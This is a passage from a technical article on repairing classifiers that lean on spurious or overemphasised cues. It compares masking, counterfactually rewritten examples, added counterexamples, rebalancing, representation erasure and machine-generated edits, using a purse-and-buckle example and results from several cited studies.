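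The heatmaps can also be inaccurate, so a mask may cover a conspicuous buckle that the network hardly uses. If the object is small, the mask may cover all of it, and further training on the remaining background would teach the network a spurious cue.

### Masking the buckle

In 2021, Singla and colleagues proposed a remedy in which a person names the part to hide. This avoids these problems with heatmaps, but they didn't test it. MaskTune's ImageNet experiment comes close to a test, but it hid whatever the heatmap highlighted and didn't measure accuracy with and without a particular part.

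Adding a masked copy of each photograph while keeping the original, as *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* does, still lets the classifier use buckles. In the three-cue example, the best rule for the combined set is still to follow any two of the three cues.

The masked copies also make training favour that rule much more strongly, because they widen its accuracy advantage over using the buckle alone. The advantage grows from 2.8 percentage points on the original photographs to 16.4 points on the combined set, where the rule is 86.4% accurate and the buckle-only predictor is 70% accurate.

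A classifier that copes with hidden buckles may still fail when the buckle is absent. After 20,500 units of training with masked copies, the two-number classifier is 99% confident in the label "purse" when a purse's buckle is hidden. When the purse has no buckle, the handle adds 4.6 to the margin but the missing buckle subtracts 6.3, so the classifier is only 15% confident. The handle doesn't outweigh the missing buckle until about 150,000 units of training. An engineer who tested only on hidden buckles would conclude far too early that the fault was gone.

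Training a real network on masked pictures also makes it less sensitive to the black patches themselves, so its accuracy on test pictures with covered buckles could rise even if it had learned nothing new about handles. A useful comparison would be a second network trained on pictures with an equal area of plain leather covered instead. Both networks should then classify photographs of purses that never had a buckle, purses with visible buckles, and belts with visible buckles. If masking the buckle works as intended, the first network will recognise more of the purses without buckles than the second and do about as well on the other two groups.

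## What adding, rewriting or rebalancing examples does

Instead of masking evidence in a picture, an engineer can change the classifier's training examples, for instance by adding purses that close with a zip or belts with buckles. Researchers have tested this mostly on text, because a person can rewrite a film review in about five minutes.

### Rewriting a review until its label changes

A counterfactual example is an existing example edited as little as possible to change its correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative. One edit changed the "worst" scenes in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. For natural language inference, the workers rewrote one of the two sentences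 in each pair so that a different label became correct. The whole study cost about $10,800.

The method works on spurious cues without anyone having to identify them. Suppose "horror" appears more often in negative reviews than in positive ones. Editors have no reason to change the word, so every review that contains it gains a near-copy with the same word and the opposite label. In the combined set, "horror" no longer predicts the label, but "worst" still does, because editors remove it when they make a review positive.

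The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals plus their 1,700 rewritten versions. The linear classifier uses only word frequencies.

| Classifier and training data | Original film reviews | Rewritten film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 81.8% |
| Linear, originals and rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
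| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| BERT, originals and rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 89.4% |

A classifier trained on rewritten reviews should do well on other rewritten reviews, so the second column is weak evidence. The Amazon and Yelp figures are more convincing, because nobody edited those reviews and they cover different products and businesses. Training on rewritten reviews lowered the score on ordinary film reviews by less than two percentage points.

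### When editors change only some of the relevant cues

The process that makes "horror" uninformative affects every word the editors leave alone, including relevant ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the danger with a pair of sentences:

1. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it.
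2. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the second sentence now contradicts the first.
3. The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. Only the verb does.
4. A model trained on many such pairs learns to check the verb and ignore the number. It then fails when "two" becomes "three", a change that a model trained on unedited pairs might have caught.

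To the model, "two" now looks just like "horror". Every edit was correct, yet together they have made the verb an overemphasised feature.

Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. Each cue is a number whose average differs between the two labels, and its strength is the size of that difference relative to the random variation. The relevant cues have a combined squared strength of 1, and so do the spurious ones. Let a be the share of the relevant cues' squared strength that belongs to the cues the editors change. The error is the average squared difference from the output of a model that uses all the relevant cues and no spurious ones, measured where the spurious cues carry no information. Working through these assumptions gives:

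error without edited examples = 1/6

error with edited examples = 1/2 − a ÷ (1 + a)

If the editors change every relevant cue, a is 1 and the error is zero. If they change only one of three equally strong cues, a is 1/3 and the error is 1/4, which is worse than adding no edited examples. The model trained without edited examples makes mistakes because it uses spurious cues, while the model trained with them makes mistakes because it ignores two of the three relevant cues. By these formulas, editing does harm whenever a is below 1/2. Joshi and He put the limit at about 0.77, which would make harm more common.

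They then tested the argument on real edits. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited ones, with only one kind of edit in each training set. They trained the comparison model on about 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column of the table shows accuracy on a different kind of edit.

| Training set | Swapped words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed numbers | Negation | Deleted words |
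|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| With swapped words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by four points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy much less, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other edits. Some of the losses may instead have occurred because half of each edited set consists of near-copies, so the comparison model saw twice as many distinct sentence pairs.

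Results were more encouraging on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where edited examples made up only 7% of the training set. Training on examples with swapped words raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points, but training on negation lowered it on two kinds, by 2 to 3 points. Adding a small share of edited examples may be safer than adding a large one, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

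Varying the edits helped more than adding edited pairs. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs but used more kinds of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, a dataset the model hadn't trained on. Adding more edited pairs from the same collection helped only up to about 2,000; beyond that, unedited pairs did better. With all the edited data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% for a similar amount of unedited data.

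The edits also strengthened the model's reliance on "not". Most negated sentences in the original data were already contradictions, and the share was even higher in the edited data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Since negation is a necessary cue by the earlier definition, this is fairly direct evidence that added examples can make overemphasis worse.

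Editors can also leave gaps when they consider only the most likely reading of a text. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful and ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor asked to reverse the sentiment of a cheerful review will usually write a gloomy one. But the cheerful reviewer may have been sarcastic and disliked the product. In their example, a sarcastic person who liked the product would write in a neutral tone. If no editor produces neutral versions, the classifier never learns to treat them the same way as the cheerful and gloomy ones. Mouli and colleagues suggest giving editors several possible contexts to work from.

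### Counterexamples that cure one error and leave the other

A purse classifier that relies on buckles can fail on a belt with a buckle or a purse without one. Images of buckled belts are often easier to collect, but adding them to the training data may not help the classifier recognise purses without buckles.

In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), Jha, Lovering and Pavlick studied this difference with artificial data. Each example was a sequence of ten numbers, and the correct label depended entirely on a "strong" cue, such as whether two neighbouring numbers were the same. A "weak" cue, the presence of the number 2, was easy to detect but irrelevant to the label. In the initial 200,000 training examples, the two cues always appeared together or not at all. The researchers then added up to 100,000 examples with only the weak cue and up to 100,000 with only the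 strong one, and trained 1,191 small networks on different combinations.

Adding weak-only examples taught the networks to stop answering "yes" whenever they found a 2. Across all the runs, it had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for examples with only the strong cue. For the hardest strong cue, adding weak-only examples didn't help, however many were added, when the training set contained ten or fewer strong-only examples.

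Suppose, for example, that the training set contains purses with a buckle and a handle, belts with a buckle, and hats with neither. The rules "a handle makes it a purse" and "a buckle and a handle together make it a purse" both fit all of these examples. The second rule classifies every belt correctly but misses purses without a buckle, so only examples of such purses can distinguish the two rules.

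Adding up to about 2,000 strong-only examples, or 1% of the original training set, improved accuracy on strong-only examples, but accuracy on examples with neither cue stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to be answering "yes" more often whenever there was no 2, without having learned the strong cue. Similarly, an engineer who added a few plain purses to the training set and tested only on plain purses could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognise them. Testing on hats and other objects without buckles would reveal the error.

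The networks needed more help when the strong cue was harder to detect. They learned the easiest strong cue, a 1 anywhere in the sequence, even when only about one example in 10,000 showed the weak cue alone. The hardest strong cue was two identical numbers in a row. For that one, training on equal numbers of examples with both cues and with only the weak cue often wasn't enough. The networks stopped using the weak cue, a 2, but didn't reliably use the repetition. Jha and colleagues caution that large pretrained models may behave differently, and a model that already detects handles well should need fewer plain purses.

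### Balancing a cue and erasing it

Another approach is to resample the training data so that a cue appears equally often with every label. Joshi and colleagues compared its effects on an irrelevant cue, "!!" added to the ends of sentences in MNLI, and a necessary one, word overlap. They counted overlap as high if more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appeared in the first, and low if fewer than 20% did.

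They balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on both. For punctuation, accuracy was about the same whether or not the test sentences ended in "!!". For overlap, accuracy varied widely. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the second sentence followed from the first, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data.

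High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" when overlap is high, but may need to know that northern Canada is cold when overlap is low. The models had never seen problems of the second kind, so the accuracy gap doesn't show that they still relied on overlap as a shortcut. When a cue is necessary, equal accuracy across groups is the wrong target, and the remedy is to add more examples of the harder kind.

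A more drastic approach is to erase the cue from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues did this by repeatedly removing whichever directions a linear classifier could use to detect it. After about 300 rounds, information about word overlap had largely disappeared, and accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Erasing "!!" did little damage. A model has to combine overlap with other evidence, such as word order, so erasing overlap also ruins the model's use of that evidence.

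Balanced training, by contrast, preserved the necessary cue, overlap. A score for how easily a probe can recover a cue barely changed for overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6, but fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!".

Unlike overlap, a buckle is good evidence by itself. In the three-cue example, a buckle appears on 90% of purses and 10% of other objects. If an engineer gives purses without buckles and other objects with buckles nine times the usual weight in training, the buckle becomes equally common in both classes and stops being informative. The best predictor for the reweighted data uses only the handle and the flap. It is right on 80% of the original photographs, compared with 90% for the buckle-only predictor the engineer wanted to improve.

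A weight of 2.25 works better than nine. The buckle then appears on 80% of purses and 20% of other objects, just like the handle and the flap. The best rule is still to follow any two of the three cues, but its advantage over using the buckle alone grows from 2.8 percentage points to 9.6. As with masked copies, training therefore pushes the model more strongly toward that rule.

### Repairs that expose another cue

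Models usually rely on several cues, so weakening one can change the effect of the others. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures of city and country cars. The background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The paper reports that many repairs reduce reliance on one of these cues while increasing reliance on the other.

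They also found a case in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for one trained on pictures with altered textures. Texture is often a relevant cue, so this looks like a repair for overemphasis that made the network rely more on a spurious cue. The evidence is thin, because with 50 validation pictures per class, the 12-point difference is only six pictures. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.3 points for the network trained on altered textures, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one.

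*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a repair can have this effect even if the model's reliance on the other cue doesn't grow. Suppose a toy classifier gives one point to the shape of a bird, three to the background and two to a watermark. A waterbird on water with a misleading watermark scores 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so the classifier gets it right. If an engineer trains away the influence of the background, the score falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier gets it wrong, because the background no longer offsets the watermark, whose weight hasn't changed.

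Alavi found this pattern in photographs of birds with added watermarks. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the influence of the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background's influence removed, to 85.8% with the watermark's removed, and to 98.2% when Alavi dealt with both cues. Losses in individual groups are therefore a poor reason to leave a spurious cue alone. They do give good reason not to suppress a relevant cue such as a buckle, because the model may need it to classify a picture correctly when the background is misleading.

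Ordinary augmentation can also have side effects. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people record how each ImageNet validation picture differed from typical pictures of its class, for example in colour, pose or lighting. They then trained many ResNet-50s that differed only in augmentation and random seed. Randomly changing the colours made the networks more robust to unusual colours and brightness but more sensitive to unusual poses. Blurring improved robustness to unusual textures but also reduced it for unusual poses. Random cropping helped with unusual poses but hurt with unusual subtypes, such as a minivan among cars.

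These results come from dividing the error rate on pictures with an unusual pose by the error rate on all pictures. If colour augmentation prevents many colour mistakes and leaves the pose mistakes unchanged, this ratio still rises. The networks may have become worse at recognising unusual poses, or they may have improved at everything else. An engineer who trains a purse classifier on recoloured pictures can find out which by comparing the actual error rates.

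### Accuracy lost by removing a spurious cue

Khani and Liang proved that removing an irrelevant cue can make a model worse, even when the relevant cues determine the answer completely. The Stanford AI Lab describes their work on its blog. The proof concerns models with more cues than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data and training picks the smallest.

In their example, the correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the z's are relevant cues. A spurious cue s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other two at zero, so y is 2 and s is 1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for z₁ and 0 for the others. With s, the model can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 for z₁ and 1 for s. Its answer is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

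The training example contained no information about z₂ or z₃, so it didn't determine either model's weights on them. The model with s happens to have the right weight on z₂ but a badly wrong one on z₃. Removing s therefore increases the error on examples where z₂ varies and reduces it where z₃ varies. More varied training data would determine both weights, which is why the blog post recommends collecting it. Khani and Liang also prove that, in their setting, removing one spurious cue can make a model more sensitive to another, which is a real increase in reliance.

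One experiment used a small network that predicted from photographs of celebrities whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network also received a number showing whether the person wore earrings. Removing this number lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, from about 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one. Keeping the number risked a much larger loss, since swapping its value cut the original network's accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

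### Edits made by machines

Generative models can now replace a cue in thousands of training pictures or sentences while keeping the label. Alavi tested a system that does this without a list of suspected cues. One model describes what the classifier's mistakes have in common, an image editor adds or removes those things, and another model rejects bad edits. The table compares accuracy for the worst group using this system and using exact edits, made by recombining the separate parts from which each picture was built.

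| Test | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Hair colour | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available |

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but they often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Better image editors should raise that share, since the system usually identified the right cue.

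The opposite failure, in which a careless edit changes the object but not the label, is rarer but much more harmful. After removing the influence of the background, Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the training pictures. Accuracy for the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. These pictures made the bird a less reliable cue to the label, so the network went back to relying on the watermark.

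Training on 12 kinds of machine-rewritten sentences also helped somewhat with text. It raised accuracy on HANS, which tests whether word overlap misleads a model, from 59.0% to 64.7%.

Alavi's system can't find an overemphasised feature, because a filter discards any suggestion that concerns the object itself. An engineer could bypass the filter and ask the editor to replace buckles with zips. The classifier would then learn from purses that have no buckle, as well as from purses whose buckle is masked. But Alavi normally edits every training picture, which suits a watermark but would teach the classifier to ignore buckles. When Alavi edited only half the examples in a simulation, the classifier still relied partly on the cue. This is a flaw when the cue is a watermark, but a purse classifier needs to keep some reliance on buckles.

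### Choosing a repair

The same technique can suit both kinds of cue if the engineer changes how far it goes:

| Change to the data or model | Irrelevant cue (food on a plate) | Overemphasised cue (a purse's buckle) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the cue without the object | Useful against false alarms | Useful against false alarms, but may not reduce misses |
| Add the object without the cue | Useful against misses | The most direct repair, if many examples with the cue remain |
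| Rewrite examples so that the label changes | Useful if the edits leave the cue alone | Useful only if the edits cover the other relevant cues too |
| Balance the cue across labels | Balance it fully | Balance it partly |
| Replace the cue and keep the label | In every example | In some examples |
| Erase the cue from the representation | Suitable, with a check for side effects | Unsuitable |

Repairs are usually scored by accuracy on the worst group, but that score doesn't show how far to reduce a model's reliance on a relevant cue such as a buckle. In the three-cue example, the predictor that doesn't use buckles misses 20% of the purses without one, while the ideal predictor misses 36%. An engineer who looked only at the worst group would choose the first, although it misclassifies 20% of all the photographs and the ideal predictor only 7.2%. That choice makes sense if next year's purses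 will mostly have zips instead of buckles. If they will look like this year's, the engineer should stop adding weight to purses without buckles once overall accuracy begins to fall.
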